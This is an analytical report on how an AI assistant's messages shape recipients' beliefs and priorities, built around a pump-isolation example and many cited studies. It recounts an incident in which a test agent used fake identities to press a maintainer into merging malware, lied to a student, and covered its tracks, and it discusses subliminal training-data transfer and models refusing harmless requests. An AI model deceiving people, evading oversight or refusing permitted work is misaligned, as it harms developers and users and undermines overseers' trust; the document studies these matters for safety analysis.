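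More recent research suggests that telling people about an AI's weaknesses helps only partly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined attempts to reduce overreliance by teaching people the patterns in a language model's failures. In the user study, the teaching helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but the researchers did not find a similar improvement in the joint accuracy of the person and the model. A notice saying "This assistant reads only the isolation log" might similarly correct the fitter's beliefs without getting her to try the breaker, so the plant would have to check both what she believes and whether she tries it.

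People may also judge reliability by the wrong evidence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier work in which people responded largely to the consistency of a language model's answers and less to their correctness. An assistant that looks up the same log entry each time will answer consistently, so a cautious fitter who asks it twice may become more confident without learning anything new about the pump.

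### An agent posing as several people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had given the agent internet access and disabled some safety filters, but had not told it to deceive anyone. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

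The maintainer has not said publicly what they believed about these accounts, but another recipient has. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, had posted a warning that the code contained hidden malware. Two accounts replied that he was mistaken, one of them posing as an engineer in Germany. Demir thought he was arguing with a human because he was being lied to, and he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. He also began to wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

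Demir was wrong about both how many parties disagreed with him and what they were. Suppose an honest reviewer misses hidden malware one time in ten. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it one time in a hundred, so their agreement would be good evidence that the code was safe. Two accounts run by one agent provide no more evidence than one account, and in this case the agent had written the malware. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) reports that one fake account claimed to have checked the code, and another thanked it for the supposedly independent review.

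The fitter at the plant could make the same mistake. If the assistant tells her that P-101 is isolated and also sends an automatic message from the "control room" saying the same, she may think two sources have confirmed it. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a shared template puts a person's name at the bottom of the message.

A false identity can also prevent readers from applying what they have correctly learned about the sender. AISI reports that after someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Readers who had learned to distrust the old account would have had no reason to distrust the new one.

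This was a single case under unusual conditions. AISI can't yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The case is still useful for the classification because Demir reached the right conclusion about the code while being wrong about who had written it. This was possible because he could test the code without trusting anyone in the discussion.

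### Whether the AI is just another part of the system

An engineer might object that this class is unnecessary because the assistant is part of the plant's equipment, so a belief about it is just another estimate of the system's state. The objection has some mathematical support. The fitter's belief about the assistant's source is one of several variables in the update function, and calling it a belief about the system would not change the number of states or which messages are grouped together.

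The objection is clearly right for some beliefs. "The assistant has lost its connection" describes the present condition of equipment, much like "the pump is live". And for an engineer whose job is to supervise a coding agent, the agent is the controlled process, so her model of the AI is mostly the same as her estimate of the system's state.

But most beliefs about the AI affect how a person interprets its later messages. The fitter's belief about P-101 mainly affects what she does with that pump, while her belief about the assistant's source affects what she will conclude from its next message about any pump. Thomas (2018) illustrates how much a person's picture of automation can matter, citing 102 incidents of unintended acceleration in cars between 2004 and 2009 in which the system worked as designed but behaved unexpectedly.

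Beliefs about other sources of information work in the same way. If the fitter trusts an indicator lamp on the breaker, that trust affects what she concludes whenever she looks at it. The most defensible boundary may therefore be between beliefs about sources and beliefs about the things they report on, with the AI as one source among many. A lamp can be wrong about the breaker, but a language model can also make claims about itself, such as that it has a sensor.

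An analyst who merged the two classes would probably miss messages that are accurate about the plant but cause a wrong model of the AI. For example, P-101 was isolated, as the assistant reported on Monday, so a reviewer who checked that message against the state of the pumps would have passed it.

The pump assistant's table of unsafe control actions has a similar mistake. It counts the assistant's false claim to have read a breaker sensor as unsafe only while P-101 is live. If one log report in a hundred is wrong, that entry covers about one in a hundred of these false claims, and any of the rest could lead the fitter to open a different pump later. The entry should drop the condition about P-101 and refer to a new sub-hazard, "a fitter believes that the assistant reads a sensor when it reads only the log".

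Merging the classes could also lead the plant to correct only the false belief about the pump. Suppose a supervisor discovers on Thursday that P-118 is live and warns the fitter before she opens it. The fitter now knows that P-118 is live but still believes the sensor exists, so on Friday she will trust the assistant about the next pump. The supervisor also has to tell her that there is no sensor, find out who else has read the same claim, and have them try the breakers on any pumps they are about to open.

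## Messages that cause wrong priorities

A reminder from the assistant that the pump restarts at noon can lead the fitter to open the casing before she tries the breaker, even if she has no false beliefs about the pump or the assistant.

A message can cause wrong priorities in two ways. It can give the recipient a false belief about what is urgent or important, for example that a restart is today when it is tomorrow. It can also change the recipient's goal, so that a recipient who has all the facts right now puts finishing on time ahead of checking.

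### Telling a false belief from a changed goal

An analyst can tell whether the message caused a false belief or changed the fitter's goal by supposing that somebody corrects all her factual beliefs, then asking whether the message still has an effect. If she learns that the restart is tomorrow and goes to try the breaker, the message worked through a false belief. Suppose instead that the restart really is at noon and she knows what a live pump could do to her. If she still opens the casing without trying the breaker, and would have tried it had she not read the message, the message changed her goal.

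In symbols, her action a(b, p) depends on her beliefs b and her priority p. The message changes her priority from p to p′, and perhaps her beliefs too. If b* stands for a full set of true beliefs, the message changed her goal in a way that matters when

a(b*, p′) ≠ a(b*, p)

Both sides use b* because she may have been wrong about other things before the message arrived.

Importance is hard to classify because "the restart matters more than the check" isn't a plain fact. Whether the site manager would accept a late restart is a fact, and the fitter can ask him. Harrington's scenario templates make a similar distinction between a person's goal and the goal of the system as a whole. Information can correct a fitter's mistaken belief about the site's goals, but a different remedy is needed if the fitter knows those goals and wants something else.

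Harrington's controller model separates goals from beliefs. Harrington also notes that different inputs may change which goal a person puts first, so this class covers more than the beliefs that messages cause. A strict classification by belief could include a false deadline as a wrong estimate of the system's state, but it would have no category for changed goals.

The test is hard to carry out on real people. Going through all the facts with the fitter also reminds her of the danger, and this reminder may restore her old priorities. Her changed goal would then look like a false belief. Asking her what she believes before correcting anything would be better.

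Signal detection theory gives a partial check that uses only her behavior. She looks at each pump's gauges and decides whether to stop and investigate. H is the share of live pumps at which she stops, F is the share of isolated pumps at which she stops, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Her sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), measures how well she tells live pumps from isolated ones. Her criterion, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], measures how much evidence of danger she needs before she stops. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses both measures to compare ways of giving people AI advice, with 290 participants in five conditions.

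| Made-up figures | Stops at live pumps | Stops at isolated pumps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a reminder about the deadline | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| After the reminder | 78.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 | 0.5 |

She reads the gauges as well as before, but now walks past about 22% of live pumps instead of 10%. The message may have changed her priorities, or it may have changed her beliefs by convincing her that live pumps are rare. Either change would raise her criterion, so the analyst still has to find out why she became less cautious.

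### The same facts in a different order

Suppose it is half past eight. Replacing the seal on P-101 takes three hours and checking the drain takes 45 minutes, so the fitter can't do both by noon. The assistant could send her either of these messages:

- "Nobody has confirmed that P-101 has drained. The restart is due at noon."
- "The restart is due at noon. Nobody has confirmed that P-101 has drained."

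After the first, she goes to the drain valve and warns the control room that the restart will be late. After the second, she starts on the casing bolts and means to look at the drain if she has time. If m is the sentence about the drain and n the one about the restart, then

U(U(s, m), n) ≠ U(U(s, n), m)

An analyst who recorded only the facts in each message would put the two in the same class, and a fact-checker would pass both.

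She may have assumed that the assistant lists the most important item first, when it lists items in the order they entered the records. A line explaining the order would correct that false belief. If she already knew how the list worked, meeting the deadline has probably replaced finishing the check as her goal. The analyst can write the same entry in either case: "The assistant puts the deadline before an unconfirmed drain while P-101 is under pressure." Software can easily enforce the matching constraint, that unfinished safety checks come first, if the assistant's reports have separate fields for checks and deadlines.

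Order can matter even more when the recipient is an AI agent. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested agents built on three models in retail and airline tasks, and reversed the order of a list of account options. In the retail tasks, the share of runs in which the agents chose the original default fell from 96.7% to 0% for one model, from 68.3% to 5% for another, and from 85% to 3.3% for the third. In the airline tasks, it fell by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points.

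An explicit priority had almost the same effect in either order, between 96.7 and 100 points in every group. Each group had only 20 tasks, with three runs per condition, but the differences are very large. An assistant that passes work to other agents should therefore say which item has priority instead of leaving them to infer it from the list.

### What people choose after reading AI summaries

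Position has had smaller effects in experiments on people. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 participants mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page, and others had none. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, with an asterisk on those that could easily be due to chance.

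| Comparison | Attitude | Intended behavior | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of benefits, against no summary | 0.25 | 0.09* | 0.04* |
| Summary of harms, against no summary | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| Summary of benefits, top against middle | 0.10* | 0.08* | −0.02* |
| Summary of harms, top against middle | −0.17 | −0.11* | −0.07* |

The first two rows mix the effects of emphasis and new information, since a summary may tell people something they didn't know. The last two rows are closer to the pump example because only the summary's position changed. Moving the summary of harms from the middle to the top made attitudes slightly more negative. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.17 means that a random person who saw it at the top would be more negative than a random person who saw it in the middle about 55% of the time. Position had no clear effect on what people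 intended to do. A fitter who has to choose one job over another might respond more strongly, but this experiment provides no direct evidence of that.

A summary can also change the emphasis of the text it summarises. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and favoured its earlier parts in 10.12%. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains the measures. A model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a mismatch counted as a change. For position, the researchers split the source into thirds and checked whether the summary resembled the first third more closely than the middle third, by a set margin. If a handover note lists ten routine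 jobs and then a blocked drain, such a summary might leave out the drain.

In the same project, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. That gap of 32 percentage points means summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy, not 32% as the university states.

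The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, which tested a somewhat different set of models, only about 1% to 2% of product-review summaries went from negative to positive. The more common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. So the 32-point gap shows how much a badly skewed summary can matter, but it is not much evidence about the average one. These readers also probably had false beliefs about the product that the original review would have corrected, so the experiment is only weak evidence that emphasis changes goals, though it is good evidence that emphasis affects choices.

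Averages may also hide the cases that matter most for safety. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries raised the sentiment score by 0.23 on average, but by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels, and that increases were also larger for hotels with few reviews. In news, *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models with human writers and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, with especially high rates for science and public health. If the same pattern holds for plant summaries, the assistant would soften reports most for the pumps in the worst condition, but nobody seems to have tested this.

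### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The official investigation found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

If an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, which is a rough guess, two operators could deal with 132 alarms in 11 minutes, or 48% of the total. If they had no way to pick out the important alarms, they would have about an even chance of reaching any particular one and about an 11% chance of reaching all of any three. More alarms would have lowered these chances, even if every alarm was accurate.

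In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the operators responded less effectively partly because there were too many alarms and the control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process. An overview might have helped them decide which alarms to deal with first.

Besides wrong priorities, the accident involved a false report to the operators about the state of the plant. The control system indicated that a control valve was open when it was shut. HSE also mentions attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators may have made these attempts because they put production first, or because they believed they could still recover the unit.

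Volume is a problem for any scheme that classifies messages one at a time. Each of the 275 alarms might have been useful if it had arrived alone, so an analyst who examined them separately could have passed them all. To capture the danger, the analyst has to include the number of unread messages in the context. For the plant assistant, an entry might be "Sends a routine update while the fitter has more than TBD unread messages and one of them reports that P-101 is live." Sending the fitter another message to correct her priorities could make things worse, because she would have to read that one too.

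Labels such as "urgent" help only if the assistant uses them sparingly. Suppose one message in a hundred needs immediate action. If the assistant marks five of the hundred as urgent, including that one, each marked message has a one in five chance of needing immediate action. If it marks ninety, the chance falls to one in ninety, and the recipient could reasonably ignore the label.

### When a deadline competes with a check

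A true statement of urgency can be more dangerous than a false one, because nobody will correct it. In one of Harrington's scenarios, a person responsible for verifying an input rarely finds errors and skips the check to save time. The assistant could encourage this without mentioning a deadline, by truthfully saying that the last forty checks found no errors. A message can also change priorities by frightening the recipient.

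The truck drivers in the Dutch port study, many of whom ignored the signs to the holding area, had their own goals. Phillips and colleagues suggest that managers may have assumed drivers wanted both to deliver and to comply with the diversions. A driver might also want to please his employer, get home, or finish before he reached the legal limit on driving hours. A sign correctly informed him that the terminal was closed, but he could know about the diversion and still drive on to see the terminal for himself, or to be near the front when it reopened.

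For these drivers, the test's result depends on whether the holding area was quicker than waiting outside the terminal. Some may have thought waiting outside was quicker. If they were wrong, telling them so would have sent them to the holding area without changing their goals. But if jumping the queue did save time, a fully informed driver might still have ignored the sign, because the delay he caused fell mostly on other people.

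Without interviews with drivers, the study can't show how many were of each kind. Phillips and colleagues also found that answers about how a driver chose an action tended to cover his beliefs as well, so they merged the questions into one about what the driver is trying to achieve, why and how. That may describe people better, but it would make it harder to decide between giving a driver new information and changing his incentives.

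Their main practical suggestion, which works for both kinds of driver, is to show drivers that the holding area offers the earliest entry when the terminal reopens. The port would have to make that true. The plant could likewise move the restart time whenever a safety check overruns, so the fitter no longer has to choose between checking the drain and meeting the deadline.

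## Why the same text is safe for one reader and hazardous for another

Shortly after eight in the morning, while the electrician is still working through the day's isolation orders, the assistant sends the message "The log shows that P-101 is isolated." to a technician who works at the plant every day and a contractor on her first visit. Both think there is a 50% chance that the pump is live, and both think the log shows an isolated pump as isolated 95% of the time. The technician knows that the log records isolation orders, and he thinks that at this hour it shows 30% of live pumps as isolated. The contractor comes from a site where nobody makes an entry before testing the breaker, so she puts that figure at 1%.

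Bayes' rule gives the chance that each of them should assign to the pump being live after reading the message. If r is the share of live pumps that the log wrongly shows as isolated, then

P(live | message) = (r × 0.5) / (r × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = r / (r + 0.95)

The chance is 24% for the technician, whose r is 0.30, and about 1% for the contractor, whose r is 0.01. Suppose each of them tests the breaker before opening the casing only if the chance is above 5%. The technician then tests it, and the contractor opens the casing without testing.

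The same text falls into two message classes. It has the same effect on the contractor as "You can open P-101 now," but its effect on the technician is closer to that of "Somebody has ordered the isolation of P-101." An analyst therefore can't classify a text without specifying who reads it.

The contractor reasoned correctly. Any reader who thinks r is below 5% will open the casing, and at her last site that would have been sensible. But if the technician is right about this plant, roughly one in four pumps in this situation is live. The assistant could have protected her with a longer message, such as "The log shows an isolation order for P-101, but at this hour three in ten live pumps have one." She would then also have put the chance that the pump was live at 24%, and tested the breaker.

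The three variables used for the fitter would not have separated these two readers, because both know that the source is the log. They differ in how much they trust it, so the analyst has to track trust as well.

### Five ways for readers to differ

Trust is one of several differences that can make a text safe for one reader and hazardous for another.

| What differs | Safe for a reader who | Hazardous for a reader who |
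|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Starts at a 50% chance that the pump is live | Starts at 10%, because every recent pump was ready |
| Interpretation | Takes "isolated" to mean only that the power is off, and checks the drain | Takes it to mean that the pump is drained too, when only the power is off |
| Trust | Thinks the log shows 30% of live pumps as isolated | Thinks it shows 1% of them as isolated |
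| Available actions | Can test the breaker in a minute | Has to cross the site to test it |
| Vulnerability | Has healthy lungs, and reads that the vapour in the pump house is below the limit | Has severe asthma, and reads the same message |

A reader who knows the log is unreliable can still be misled by it if his prior belief is wrong. Suppose a second technician agrees that the log shows 30% of live pumps as isolated, but starts at a 10% chance that P-101 is live. After the message, he puts the chance at (0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or 3.4%, and opens the casing. He needs to hear that today's pumps are less likely to be ready than last week's. Telling him more about the log won't help, because he already knows its faults.

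The actions available to a reader affect how sure she has to be. If testing the breaker takes c minutes and opening a live pump is as bad for her as losing L minutes, she does better on average by testing whenever the chance that the pump is live exceeds c/L. If the walk to the breaker takes ten minutes, a threshold of 5% implies that she rates opening a live pump as no worse than losing 200 minutes. Nobody would knowingly treat the danger as that minor, so the threshold describes a habit better than a considered choice. Distance still matters, because with the same L, a one-minute test lowers the threshold to 0.5%, and the contractor would test the breaker even though she puts the chance at only 1%. The plant could therefore make the same message safer by fitting a test point beside the pump.

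Vulnerability differs from the other four because it can matter even when two readers form the same true belief and do the same thing. Both readers of the vapour message correctly believe that the level is below the limit and go in, but only the one with asthma ends up in hospital. The recipient state as defined so far contains beliefs and priorities, so a classification based on it would not distinguish the two readers. The analyst can instead include the asthma in the context of the unsafe control action, as in "The assistant tells a fitter with asthma that she can enter the pump house while there is solvent vapour in it." However, the assistant may have no way of knowing about the asthma.

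### When readers move in opposite directions

The technician and the contractor both became more confident that the pump was isolated, but by different amounts. A message can also make one reader more confident of a claim and another less confident, even if both reason well.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

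Something similar could happen with the message "The lamp on the P-101 breaker is lit." Suppose that on some panels a lit lamp means the power is on, and on others it means the lock is on. Two fitters agree about how each kind of panel works and that the lamps are right 99% of the time. Each starts at a 50% chance that the pump is live, but one is 99% sure that the lamp on this panel shows power, and the other is 99% sure that it shows the lock. After the message, the first puts the chance that the pump is live at 98% and the second puts it at 2%.

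The direction in which a reader moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable she thinks the message is if the pump is live, divided by how probable she thinks it is if the pump is isolated. Above 1, the message makes her more confident that the pump is live, and below 1, less. Two readers, A and B, update in opposite directions about a hypothesis H after seeing data D when

[P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)] < 0

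Jern and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the readers agree on how everything in the situation is related and the data are evidence about other matters only through H. A third factor, such as the kind of panel or the color Smith is playing, has to affect the data by some other route. When they simulated small networks with such a factor and filled in the probabilities at random, the two readers moved further apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. Random networks are not a sample of real situations, so these figures show only that the result doesn't need very special conditions.

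Jern and colleagues reinterpret an older study in which Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a breakdown that the plant had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that supporters may expect breakdowns and judge a plant by whether it contains them, while opponents may see any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant. An assistant that reported "The relief valve lifted and the pressure came back down" might get the same two reactions from two operators.

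Jern and colleagues' own experiment gave what they call "qualified support" for the theory. They asked 417 people to judge which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then showed them two conflicting test results. In one condition, the result that contradicted a participant's first judgement named a rare disease, so it was probably wrong and the participant should have become more certain. When people were reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, becoming less certain was the most common response even in this condition, at 40%. All participants saw the same chart of how common the diseases were, while the test results varied. This is mathematically equivalent to giving people different starting beliefs and the same results, but it may not feel equivalent to them.

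Experiments on political persuasion suggest that the same information rarely moves people's views in opposite directions. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock draws on a series of randomized trials to argue that nearly everyone moves a little in the direction of the information, and he calls backfire "rare to nonexistent". His 2021 draft of the book describes an experiment in which people read a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favor of a flat tax, then rated their support for one on a seven-point scale. The table compares them with people who read no article.

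| Sample | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

All four groups moved toward the senator's position, although the smallest change could easily be due to chance. Coppock reports that a typical effect is about five percentage points and that a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

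The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Coppock points out in a 2019 draft that Bayes' rule allows a belief to change by any amount in either direction, depending on what the person believes about the evidence. Beliefs moving in parallel therefore don't show that people follow the rule, but they suggest that if people do, they interpret this sort of evidence in similar ways. Jern and colleagues describe what should happen when people who follow the rule interpret evidence differently.

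The messages also differ. Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments designed to push people in a particular direction. That direction is clear in an article in favor of a flat tax, whereas a chess position or a lit lamp doesn't state a conclusion. Coppock also excludes cues about which groups hold a view. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a later study of messages about COVID-19, reports both backlash and parallel persuasion.

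This suggests that a plant assistant should assume a plain claim such as "P-101 is isolated" shifts every reader's belief in the same direction, but check whether a bare observation or somebody's endorsement could shift readers in opposite directions. "The night shift skipped this check" might encourage a fitter who admires the night shift and alarm one who doesn't. The assistant could make the lamp message unambiguous by adding what a lit lamp means on this panel.

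I would be cautious about extending Coppock's results much further than that. He measured average changes in groups, and an average can rise while some members move the other way. He also measured opinions about policy, which nobody had to act on right away.

A message can shift every reader's beliefs in the same way without being equally safe for all of them. Suppose it halves each reader's odds that a pump is live. A fitter who started at 50% falls to 33% and still tests the breaker. One who started at 8% falls to about 4%, below the threshold for testing, and opens the casing.

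### Scoring an answer with and without its reader

Most AI safety tests score an answer without considering who receives it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was an early exception, which tests for answers that are safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group. Most people who ask how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous may just be curious, but an answer could put someone with depression at risk. An AI agent can order beer for most users without harm, but the same order could harm a pregnant user.

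The pregnant user is more vulnerable to the outcome, while the user with depression may have a different goal and so act differently on the same true belief. The examples from In and colleagues also include people with criminal records, such as a convicted arsonist who asks how to start a fire quickly, where the danger is mostly to others. A hazard analyst would want separate entries for these cases, because a warning about alcohol in pregnancy might protect the pregnant user, but a warning about fire would do little to stop an arsonist.

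The benchmark contains 1,507 requests that are harmful given the user's profile. Another 429 are harmless because they come with a different user's profile, such as that of a healthy adult with no criminal record. The models could see the profile, and refusing a harmful request counted as a pass. The 18 models tested, all now old, refused an average of 18.6% of the harmful requests and fulfilled 81.6% of the harmless ones.

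Refusing 18.6% of the harmful requests means fulfilling 81.4% of them. So the average model helped the users whom an answer could hurt about as often as it helped the users whom it couldn't, although it had been given enough information to tell them apart. The average hides some differences between models:

| Model | Refused when harmful for the user | Refused when harmless for the user |
|---|---|---|
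| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the three models at distinguishing between users, but it refused nearly a third of the users who were in no special danger. Gemma 2 27B refused the harmless requests more often than the harmful ones.

Scoring by refusal is crude because it gives no credit for an answer that supplies the information along with the one warning this user needs. Telling the contractor that the log records orders would be much more useful than refusing to discuss P-101.

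*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rated the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first without any information about the user and then with the user's circumstances in view. Without that information, the advice scored about 5, which counted as safe. For users with low vulnerability, the informed scores were 5 to 6, so the uninformed score was slightly too low. For users with medium vulnerability, the informed score for health advice was about 4, while the score for financial advice barely changed. The gap between the informed and uninformed scores was wider for the most vulnerable users, and adding context to the prompt that a user might realistically disclose did not close it.

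A safety score that ignores the reader is too high for the people who have the most to lose from bad advice. This problem is hard to see in the average score because most users may well be in the low-vulnerability group.

Some tests vary the user and the conversation together, which makes them weaker evidence about whether a text's effect depends on who reads it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion chatbot Replika in conversations with simulated users. One type of reply often mirrored or affirmed what the user had said. When simulated users with an eating disorder expressed an intention to do something risky, 74.3% of these replies were harmful. Simulated users with anxiety received fewer harmful replies. But the two kinds of user said different things and got different answers, so the study shows that Replika was worse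 for some users, not that the same text affected them differently.

### When the recipient is another model

Lists of numbers provide the clearest case of one text affecting two recipients differently. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe how it works in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). An experimenter tells one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes outputs containing anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then trains a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences and asks it for its favorite animal. The student sometimes answers "cat", although those sequences never mention cats.

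Here the message is a set of training data, and the update is a change to the student's weights. A person who read the sequences would learn nothing about cats, and an analyst who judged them by their meaning would put them in the "no change" class. For some models they belong in a different class, probably the one for messages that change priorities.

Researchers disagree about which models such texts affect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million sequences, written by a Qwen model. The student built on that Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on a Llama model named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but the difference is very large.

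Other experiments found different limits on the effect. Cloud and colleagues found that it largely required teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect overall, but found essentially none in a Ministral model and a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot, and found that teacher and student did not need to share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer between two models could also be asymmetric, so a test in one direction doesn't show what happens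 in the other.

The way a developer trains the student matters too. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α scales the correction. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not require low-rank adapters. The use of base models may explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have settled the question.

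A single trained model can behave like two different recipients depending on its system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Some of this gap comes from the prompts themselves, since models trained under other prompts also named wolves about 18% of the time when the test prompt called them ChatGPT. But most of it depended on using the training prompt at test time.

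For an AI recipient, the analyst would have to specify the model, the training method and the prompt. Testing training data on one model provides little assurance that the data is safe for another. A fondness for wolves is harmless, but Nief and colleagues raise the concern that somebody could deliberately use the effect to instill other behavior, although they consider it an unstable channel. The danger arises when a developer trains one model on another's output, for example by training next year's plant assistant on this year's replies. These experiments provide no evidence that an assistant would pick up a trait just by reading numbers in a conversation.

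### Which reader to classify for

An analyst who classified each message for everybody who might read it would soon have too many classes. With the fitter's original three variables, a reader who starts in a known state can end up in any of 18 states. Two readers can end up in 18 × 18 = 324 combinations, three in 5,832 and ten in about 3.6 trillion. Grouping by action reduces this to four combinations for two readers and 1,024 for ten, but a plant has more than ten people. The analyst therefore has to choose a smaller set of readers, and there are three obvious ways to do so.

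The analyst can classify a message by its worst-case reader, calling it unsafe if it is unsafe for anyone who might plausibly read it. Every message is then either safe or unsafe, however many readers it has. This fits STPA's worst-case reasoning. For "The log shows that P-101 is isolated", the worst-case reader is the contractor, and the longer message that protects her takes the technician only a few more seconds to read.

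The approach works less well when protecting one reader means withholding something from the others. If an answer would harm one reader in a thousand and the only safe alternative is to refuse, the other 999 get no answer. Refusing does more good than harm only if the harm to the one is more than 999 times the average benefit to each of the rest. A death may be that harmful, but a mild upset is unlikely to be.

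A message may also have no single worst-case reader. "Lock off the motor yourself if the electrician is late" is dangerous for a contractor who has never done it. "Leave the motor to the electrician" protects her, but the electrician's trainee, who was supposed to lock it off, may read the message and leave the motor live. A message safe for both readers would have to specify who should do what.

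The analyst can specify who the system is for and classify messages for that audience. Several recent benchmarks do this. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 specific risks to older people who use chatbots, grouped into 13 types within five broader categories, and mentions comparable tests for children and young people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a trial benchmark for American adolescents who discuss their mental health with AI.

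Naming an audience lets the analyst estimate how many people a bad answer would reach. The adolescent benchmark calculates monthly exposure to a model m in a category of problem c as

E = N × f × π × q

where N is the number of young people who use AI for mental health advice, f is how often they do so each month, π is the model's share of that use, and q is the share of conversations in that category. The paper takes N as 5.4 million. If, to make up the other figures, each of them had four conversations a month, half of them with one model, and 1% concerned self-harm, that model would have 108,000 such conversations a month. An answer that was unsafe in one of these conversations in a thousand would then do harm about a hundred times a month. The estimate is only as good as its inputs, and the benchmark has to assume how often young people use AI.

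This approach is weak because people outside the intended audience will also read the messages. A plant could state that its assistant is for staff who have completed the site induction, which explains what the log records. The contractor would then be outside the audience, and the message that endangers her would pass the analysis. Somebody has to enforce this restriction, for example by issuing tablets only after the induction. People within the audience also differ. An older reader may be an expert in the subject, and an adolescent may not be in distress.

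The assistant could also keep a profile of each reader and adjust its messages accordingly. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) shows how such a profile might accumulate. It takes real users' conversations in order, extracts lasting traits from each, such as chronic conditions, state of mind, family situation and finances, and then rescores each health answer using everything the model could have learned from that user's earlier conversations. Traits may not be enough, because the danger also depends on the situation. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) therefore combines attributes such as age, disability and emotional state with the setting of the question, such as an emergency or a financial decision.

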